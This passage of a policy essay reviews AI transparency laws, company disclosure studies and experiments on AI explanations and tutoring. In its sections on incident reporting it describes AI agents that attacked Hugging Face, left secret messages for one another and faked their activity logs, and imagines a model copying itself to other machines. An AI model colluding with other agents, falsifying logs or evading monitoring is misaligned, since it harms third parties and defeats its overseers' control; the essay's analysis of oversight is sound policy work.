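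Governments would have to judge the law by intermediate signs instead, such as test scores and reported precautions. Lenient inspectors and creative accountants can make signs like these look better without making anyone safer. Jin and Leslie used hospital records for this reason, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Near misses are probably the best substitute. They are more common than disasters, and some, like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, have a victim who can report what happened even if the developer would rather not.

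## AI transparency laws and what companies have disclosed

California already had a law on reporting AI safety incidents when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI told the public about the attack, though a state official later said it fell below the law's threshold for reporting. Most AI transparency laws are too new to have been tested by many such incidents, so the rest of the evidence is mainly about what companies publish.

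### What the laws require

The table shows the main laws and whether each requires disclosure or understandability.

| Law | Who must comply | Type of duty | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Disclosure | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **California AB 2013** | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Disclosure | January 2026 | None of its own |
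| **New York RAISE Act** | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Disclosure | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Mainly large frontier developers | Disclosure, checked by an auditor | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **EU AI Act: general-purpose models** | Their developers | Mostly disclosure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
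| **EU AI Act: labelling** | Developers and users of chatbots and content generators | Disclosure | August 2026 | The same |
| **EU AI Act: high-risk systems** | Their developers | Understandability | December 2027 or August 2028 | The same |

SB 53 is the model for the New York and Illinois laws. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also:

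- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from each new model, and how far outsiders took part in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from models that its own staff use.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

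SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. A developer may have weak safeguards if it describes them truthfully, and it may weaken them further if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. But a large developer can be fined for breaking a commitment that is still in its framework, which makes formerly voluntary commitments enforceable.

That gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes this, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company considers the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just large enough to face it. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in sales would be $600 million.

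New York and Illinois require most incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with this office and help fund it, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

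Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking what companies say. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any American state. The state's whistleblower rules start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

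AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of where their training data came from, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and whether any of it was synthetic (generated by a computer). The law has no revenue threshold, so it covers many companies that SB 53 leaves out.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest understandability requirement, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the results and use them appropriately. The instructions must also state the system's accuracy and known limitations. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision. This second requirement serves a different audience, because someone who was refused a loan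 may not understand an explanation that satisfies a bank's analysts.

The duties on design and instructions have not yet taken effect. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

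The Act's labelling duties began on 2 August 2026, although content generators already on sale got a few extra months to comply with one of them. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. People learn from these labels only that AI was involved. In the experiment on flattering advice, knowing this did not significantly change how much the flattery swayed people.

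The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

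### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the attack

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

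OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so Arnold and Llerena thought the testing condition was arguably met. They were less sure about the deception itself, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The catastrophic risk condition looked hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

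More evidence of deception has come out since then. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Much of this comes from an investigation that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published in late August. The state official told lawmakers on 10 August, before the investigation was published, that the attack "did not meet the threshold", so the official may have had fewer facts.

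A basic flaw in the definition is that a developer often can't tell whether an incident is reportable until somebody has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should produce this information, so a law should not make developers establish it before reporting. They would require a report whenever an incident reveals an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if nobody gets hurt. Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had to give only the date, why the attack qualified, a short description and whether it involved a model in internal use.

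Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener is defending his own bill, but a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI also thought it could have led to measures against such incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

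### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify", which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report titled *Trust but Verify*. If governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof of danger, they may act too late. So the state lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the disclosures, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

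This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since it produces information while the technology is still fairly easy to change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance.

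Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report now have a stake in the subject. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

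Critics also say that lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions. Legislative analyses from the California State Assembly confirm that in mid-2025 the bill allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer, but by September a state department could only advise the Legislature to do so. If a developer found a way to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, California would need a new law to cover that developer. But not every change favoured the companies. The earlier version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law counts deaths and serious injuries together and sets the limit at 50.

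SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people the rules protect. For example, an engineer who builds data-centre software might notice that a model has been copying itself to other machines. Ordinary California law protects the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but SB 53's added protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule would not apply.

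Under SB 53, a large developer must let employees who qualify for whistleblower protection report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on its investigation. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections may be the law's best check on what companies disclose, because employees can see things that no published document contains.

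California may soon add more verification. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations, which appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

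The recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. This cap is closer to the common rule in the economic models than anything else California has passed or proposed, because it could limit how fast every covered developer moves. However, it would not apply to a developer that stayed outside California's jurisdiction.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

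Since 2023, researchers have scored AI companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, which has 100 indicators and gives each company a score out of 100. The indicators cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects after release. Each indicator has a written standard for what counts as enough disclosure.

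| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public documents |
| **2024** | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| **2025** | 13 | 40 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' search for six |

The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable. The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers changed many of them for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied for the lowest score at 14. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change of method. That year the researchers asked companies to write reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

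Scores also fell at companies that had been in the index before, so the addition of new companies can't explain the whole decline. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder indicators could account for some of these losses. The clearest sign of a real decline is information that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

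Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that has. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from training on the test questions.

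Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies in an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses and has less to lose by revealing its methods than a company competing to build the most capable model.

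The researchers finished the 2025 scores before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are a useful baseline for the new American laws but can't show what SB 53 achieved. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

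### Changes that companies did not announce

The index measures what a company discloses at one time, but a safety framework can change after publication. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied whether readers could learn about these changes from the company's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Zhu collected the public versions and compared 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of the companies.

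A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow. The eight revisions that came with an account from the company contained 392 material changes in total.

| What readers could learn from the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment or group of commitments affected, and whether it became stronger or weaker** | 140 | 36% |
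| **The commitment or group affected, but not how it changed** | 134 | 34% |
| **Nothing about the change** | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. A more lenient standard, counting only changes the account left out completely, gives 30%. Neither figure includes xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of them.

Some of the changes that companies left out of their summaries were important. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It dropped both the multiple and the dates from the revised framework, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its discretion. It did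 not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

Anthropic's largest revision, which ended its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, contained 86 material changes. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments that bound it alone, but did not disclose in that explanation that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

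Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them to another document. This figure overstates the overall weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. When those are included, just under half of all changes were weakenings. It is more troubling that, by the broader measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding weakenings, and notes that the employees who write accounts of the changes may be keener to describe new measures.

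The exact figures depend on judgement. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying the changes and made the final decisions, with help from versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. No other person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 items, they put the broader measure of silence at 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. They also often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or partial.

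SB 53 does little to fix this problem. A developer must justify a material change to its framework, but it can comply with a general explanation that doesn't list the individual changes. The EU's code of practice requires a record of how and why a framework changed, but a company can also write this in general terms. Companies left changes unmentioned slightly more often in the five revisions published after SB 53 took effect (67%) than in the three before it (60%), though eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

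Companies could show how their frameworks have changed by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision, which would take little effort. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu examined closely, the copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two. Zhu recommends that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Such a list would help Illinois's auditors, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework will treat every weakened promise as the proper standard. Companies also need the list to match their rivals' safeguards.

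### What training-data summaries leave out

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in laws on training data and describe each as a gap. The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the facts it makes companies publish. For example, a novelist can learn from an AB 2013 summary that a model's training data included copyrighted work, but not whether it included a particular book. To find out, the novelist would need the company to let people search the dataset or check whether a given text is in it.

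Disclosure rules are hard to enforce when others cannot easily check what companies disclose. A model may have learned from a book without ever reproducing a passage, so failing to extract the text does not show that the book was absent from the training data. Testing is even less help in checking how the company got the data. Questioning a chatbot cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their personal information, or whether the workers who labelled the data received the pay the company reported. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints from workers, data suppliers or consumers may have to prompt checks on these matters.

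Publishing the facts does not necessarily change what companies do. If the novelist finds out that the book is in the dataset, that helps only if the novelist can then demand payment or removal. AB 2013 creates no right to either, so this depends on copyright law and the cost of a lawsuit.

Shen and colleagues' three gaps also apply to safety disclosures, but some are easier to close there. For example, repeating a safety test on a public model is far easier than reconstructing its training data. Governments can also set the consequences in advance, such as by requiring stronger safeguards once a test result exceeds a given level. SB 53 leaves companies to choose both the level and the safeguards.

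### Publication, accuracy, action and harm

The record is strongest on publication. Companies do publish safety frameworks and test results, but little of this is due to SB 53. According to the law's preamble, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law makes it illegal to withdraw a framework and covers companies that might not have written one. Companies can still remove older versions. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework it keeps alongside its main policy, so readers can no longer check the framework's list of changes against them.

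Much less is known about whether the disclosures are accurate. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but nobody routinely checks what companies say. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outside checks can uncover more, as the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did when it revealed details that OpenAI's first summary had left out. But OpenAI limited the investigation to activity from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

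Officials have acted on AI companies' disclosures, which often doesn't happen in many other industries. After the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation, lawmakers held a hearing and the governor ordered new rules. However, they were responding to information that Hugging Face and OpenAI had volunteered. California has not yet published anything from the reports that SB 53 requires. Its first summary of reported incidents is due from January 2027, and the state must remove anything that would identify a company.

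Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. This helps if public warnings would make rivals speed up, but it leaves a few officials to decide whether a report matters. Arnold and Llerena want states to share more of this information with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

Nobody can yet say whether these laws have reduced harm. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and neither have the EU's main duties on high-risk systems. Wan and colleagues measured how much companies disclosed, and Zhu measured how well they explained their revisions, but neither study measured harm. More time may not answer the question, because researchers will struggle to find a comparison like the one between Los Angeles and Orange County. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so people in Ohio will get whatever protection Illinois's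 audits provide. Researchers could compare developers just above SB 53's revenue threshold with those just below it, but very few companies train models that large.

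## Whether explanations and learnable tools help the people who use them

Testing whether understandable AI helps people is far easier than testing a disclosure law. Researchers give two groups the same AI system, explain it to only one group, and compare how well each does. The belief that people should understand their tools is much older than these experiments.

### Tools that teach their users

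The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, called a tool "convivial" if anyone can easily use it for their own purposes, without needing a licence or being obliged to use it. The alphabet, the printing press and most hand tools met his definition. Cars were becoming less convivial because owners could no longer repair them with pliers and a screwdriver. Illich thought the design of tools largely determines how much people can learn on their own. People who can't learn from the tool itself need a course or an expert, and they come to depend on whoever provides that help.

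People can be free to use a tool without understanding it. Illich called the telephone convivial because callers could say anything to anyone, but he also complained that city people used it without knowing how it worked. Similarly, anybody can use a chatbot for their own purposes, but few people know how it produces an answer.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted tools that teach people as they use them. *Mindstorms* (1980) describes Logo, a programming language children use to steer a "turtle", a small robot or a shape on a screen that draws a line as it moves. FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees to the right. A child who tries to draw a triangle with turns of 60 degrees gets part of a hexagon instead, and can work out from the drawing that the turtle has to turn 120 degrees. Papert complained that in many schools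 "the computer is being used to program the child", and wanted the child to program the computer.

Papert reported that hundreds of children became quite sophisticated programmers, which is good evidence that they could learn the tool. He also expected programming to change how they learned everything else, but the evidence for that is weaker. In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984), Roy Pea and Midian Kurland found that children who had spent a year programming in Logo planned no better than children who had not.

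Illich and Papert did not write their ideas as hypotheses, but experiments can check at least three predictions that follow from them:

- People who can see how a tool works will be better at predicting what it will do.
- They will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
- After using a learnable tool, they will be better at the task without it.

### A visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight facts about each apartment or only two, its floor area and number of bathrooms. In the main comparisons, every group saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices,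 so only the presentation of the model differed.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden, even though following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

People who could see the model's formula were also worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They corrected this price less than people who couldn't see the formula. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants.

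The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model's, and those who were shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. So the harm came partly from the screen's layout and the order of the steps, which a designer can change. The participants were members of the public doing a short task, and a valuer who used the same formula every day might not find it distracting.

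### Explaining one answer at a time

Many AI systems have no formula short enough to show anyone, so designers explain individual answers instead. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in earlier studies that found such explanations helpful, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores. In one of those studies, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone detected them 87% of the time.

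Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer.

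That small difference could be chance, but it combined two larger effects that roughly cancelled out. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern, even though a person had written those explanations. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on its mistakes by about 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to distrust the AI.

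Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

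The result depended much more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human oversight gets weaker as AI overtakes people at more tasks, and explanations of the kind in these experiments don't restore it.

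### Explanations written by language models

Highlighting words is a crude way to explain a model's answer. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, even a wrong one, and the argument may not describe how the model reached the answer.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested persuasive explanations on 320 people. The participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected persuasive explanations to lower participants' accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed in any group. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than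 when it gave none. In an exploratory analysis, this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made the AI wrong exactly half the time. Participants who had finished high school judged its answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument in its favour, and some saw arguments for and against it. (Two further groups saw the model's written reasoning or a summary of it.)

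The value of an explanation depends on how harmful it is to believe a wrong answer. Suppose the AI gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the user gains a point for every right answer accepted. The top two rows of the table are the study's acceptance rates, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Answer only | Argument in favour | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 60.4 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
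| **Wrong answers accepted** | 54.2 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| **Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point** | 6.2 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| **Score if a wrong answer costs 5 points** | −210.6 | −216.0 | −166.8 |

The argument in favour made users more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. It still helps someone doing a quiz, because it adds 13.6 right answers and only 3.8 wrong ones. But if a wrong answer loses more than about 3.6 times what a right one gains, the user is better off without the argument. If it loses 5 times as much, a user who ignored the AI completely would score zero and beat all three groups.

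Hearing both sides gives the best score in either case, but the study was too small to be sure of this. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and chance could easily explain the differences in the row for wrong answers. The warning about false trust also goes further than the data support. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 44% among those who saw the argument in favour.

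### When people can check the argument

Explanations sometimes help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with LSAT questions in which a language model's explanations raised people's agreement with right advice from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the rate at which they recovered from wrong advice from 27.5% to 47.5%. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, though they still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice.

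*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. For example, a reader can check each step of an argument about a logic puzzle and find the faulty one. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanations were about whether a particular student would pass a course. No argument can prove that, so readers could judge only whether the explanations sounded plausible.

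This can't be the whole answer, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people worse at catching errors. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and a fuller argument may give readers more to check. In the newer experiment, explanations by human experts helped less than the language model's, which fits that guess.

Links to evidence also let people check an AI's claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) studied a chatbot that cited the steps of analysis behind each claim about a dataset. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable sources had a similar effect on answers to factual questions. However, *Enhancing Understanding of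 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the sources.

The largest review of newer systems is more favourable to explanations than its predecessor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations.

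That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis was exploratory and studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The comparison also has the flaw that Bansal and colleagues identified. When the AI is usually right, a merely persuasive explanation will improve people's results by making them agree with it more often. The review doesn't report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two.

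### Models simple enough to understand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read in full, rather than try to explain complicated ones.

She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because a perfect match would be the model itself. If a simple explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is false in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

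The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, the difference is often negligible. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for a short list of rules instead, and it found one that predicts an arrest within two years for:

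- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anybody with more than three earlier offences.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can check it against their own record and notice a clerical error. Anyone can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and object.

A readable model may be most useful to the people who check it, even if it doesn't help the people who use it to make decisions. In the apartment experiments, a visible formula made people worse at catching errors. This appears to count against Rudin, but those people had to use the formula while making a decision. An expert reviewing the formula could see that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, and correct it before anybody relied on it.

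Rudin's option isn't available for much of what people now use AI for, because no short list of rules can translate a letter, write a program or hold a conversation. The models that can do these things have billions of parameters, and specialists are still working out how they produce an answer. But an organisation can often choose whether to use such a model for a particular decision. A bank that uses a language model to help write letters can still use a one-page scorecard to decide who gets a loan.

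Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one, a transparency requirement, would make anyone who introduces a black box also report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A regulator or court could then use those facts to make a specific decision.

### Learning with a chatbot

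Papert hoped that people would learn by using a tool. This is the hardest of the three predictions to test, because the researcher has to take the tool away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students took part, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2026), a summary of the study on a Stanford University site.

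The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions. After a teacher reviewed a topic, some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

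| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT Base** | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| **GPT Tutor** | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. They did better during practice but learned less. In surveys after the exam, they did not think they had done any worse, while students with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done.

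This is direct evidence that a design choice can reduce harm. The researchers changed how the chatbot responded when students asked for help, and most of the damage to exam results disappeared. Unlike the episode of the flattering GPT-4o, this was a controlled comparison, because the researchers gave similar students two versions of one model and compared their exam results.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, while today's leading models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. Their accuracy removes one source of confusion but makes copying more tempting. The exam came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the damage lasted.

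GPT Tutor prevented harm but didn't improve exam results. Other tutoring software has done better. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material. The study compared the tutor with a class, so it doesn't show how much students would have learned from the same exercises without AI.

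Companies have some reason to build such tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tutoring modes in 2025. But a student with homework due can switch the mode off or use a different chatbot, and students who don't notice they are learning less won't demand a better design. Schools can more easily insist on one because they can choose the software for a whole class and see exam results.

Working adults show a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that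 could have been chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That matters because companies increasingly expect programmers to supervise AI that writes code, and people who learned the job with an assistant may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

Not everyone who used the assistant learned less. Programmers who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, while those who let it do most of the work averaged below 40%. These groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the difference gives designers ideas to test, such as an assistant that asks programmers to predict what a piece of code will do before running it.

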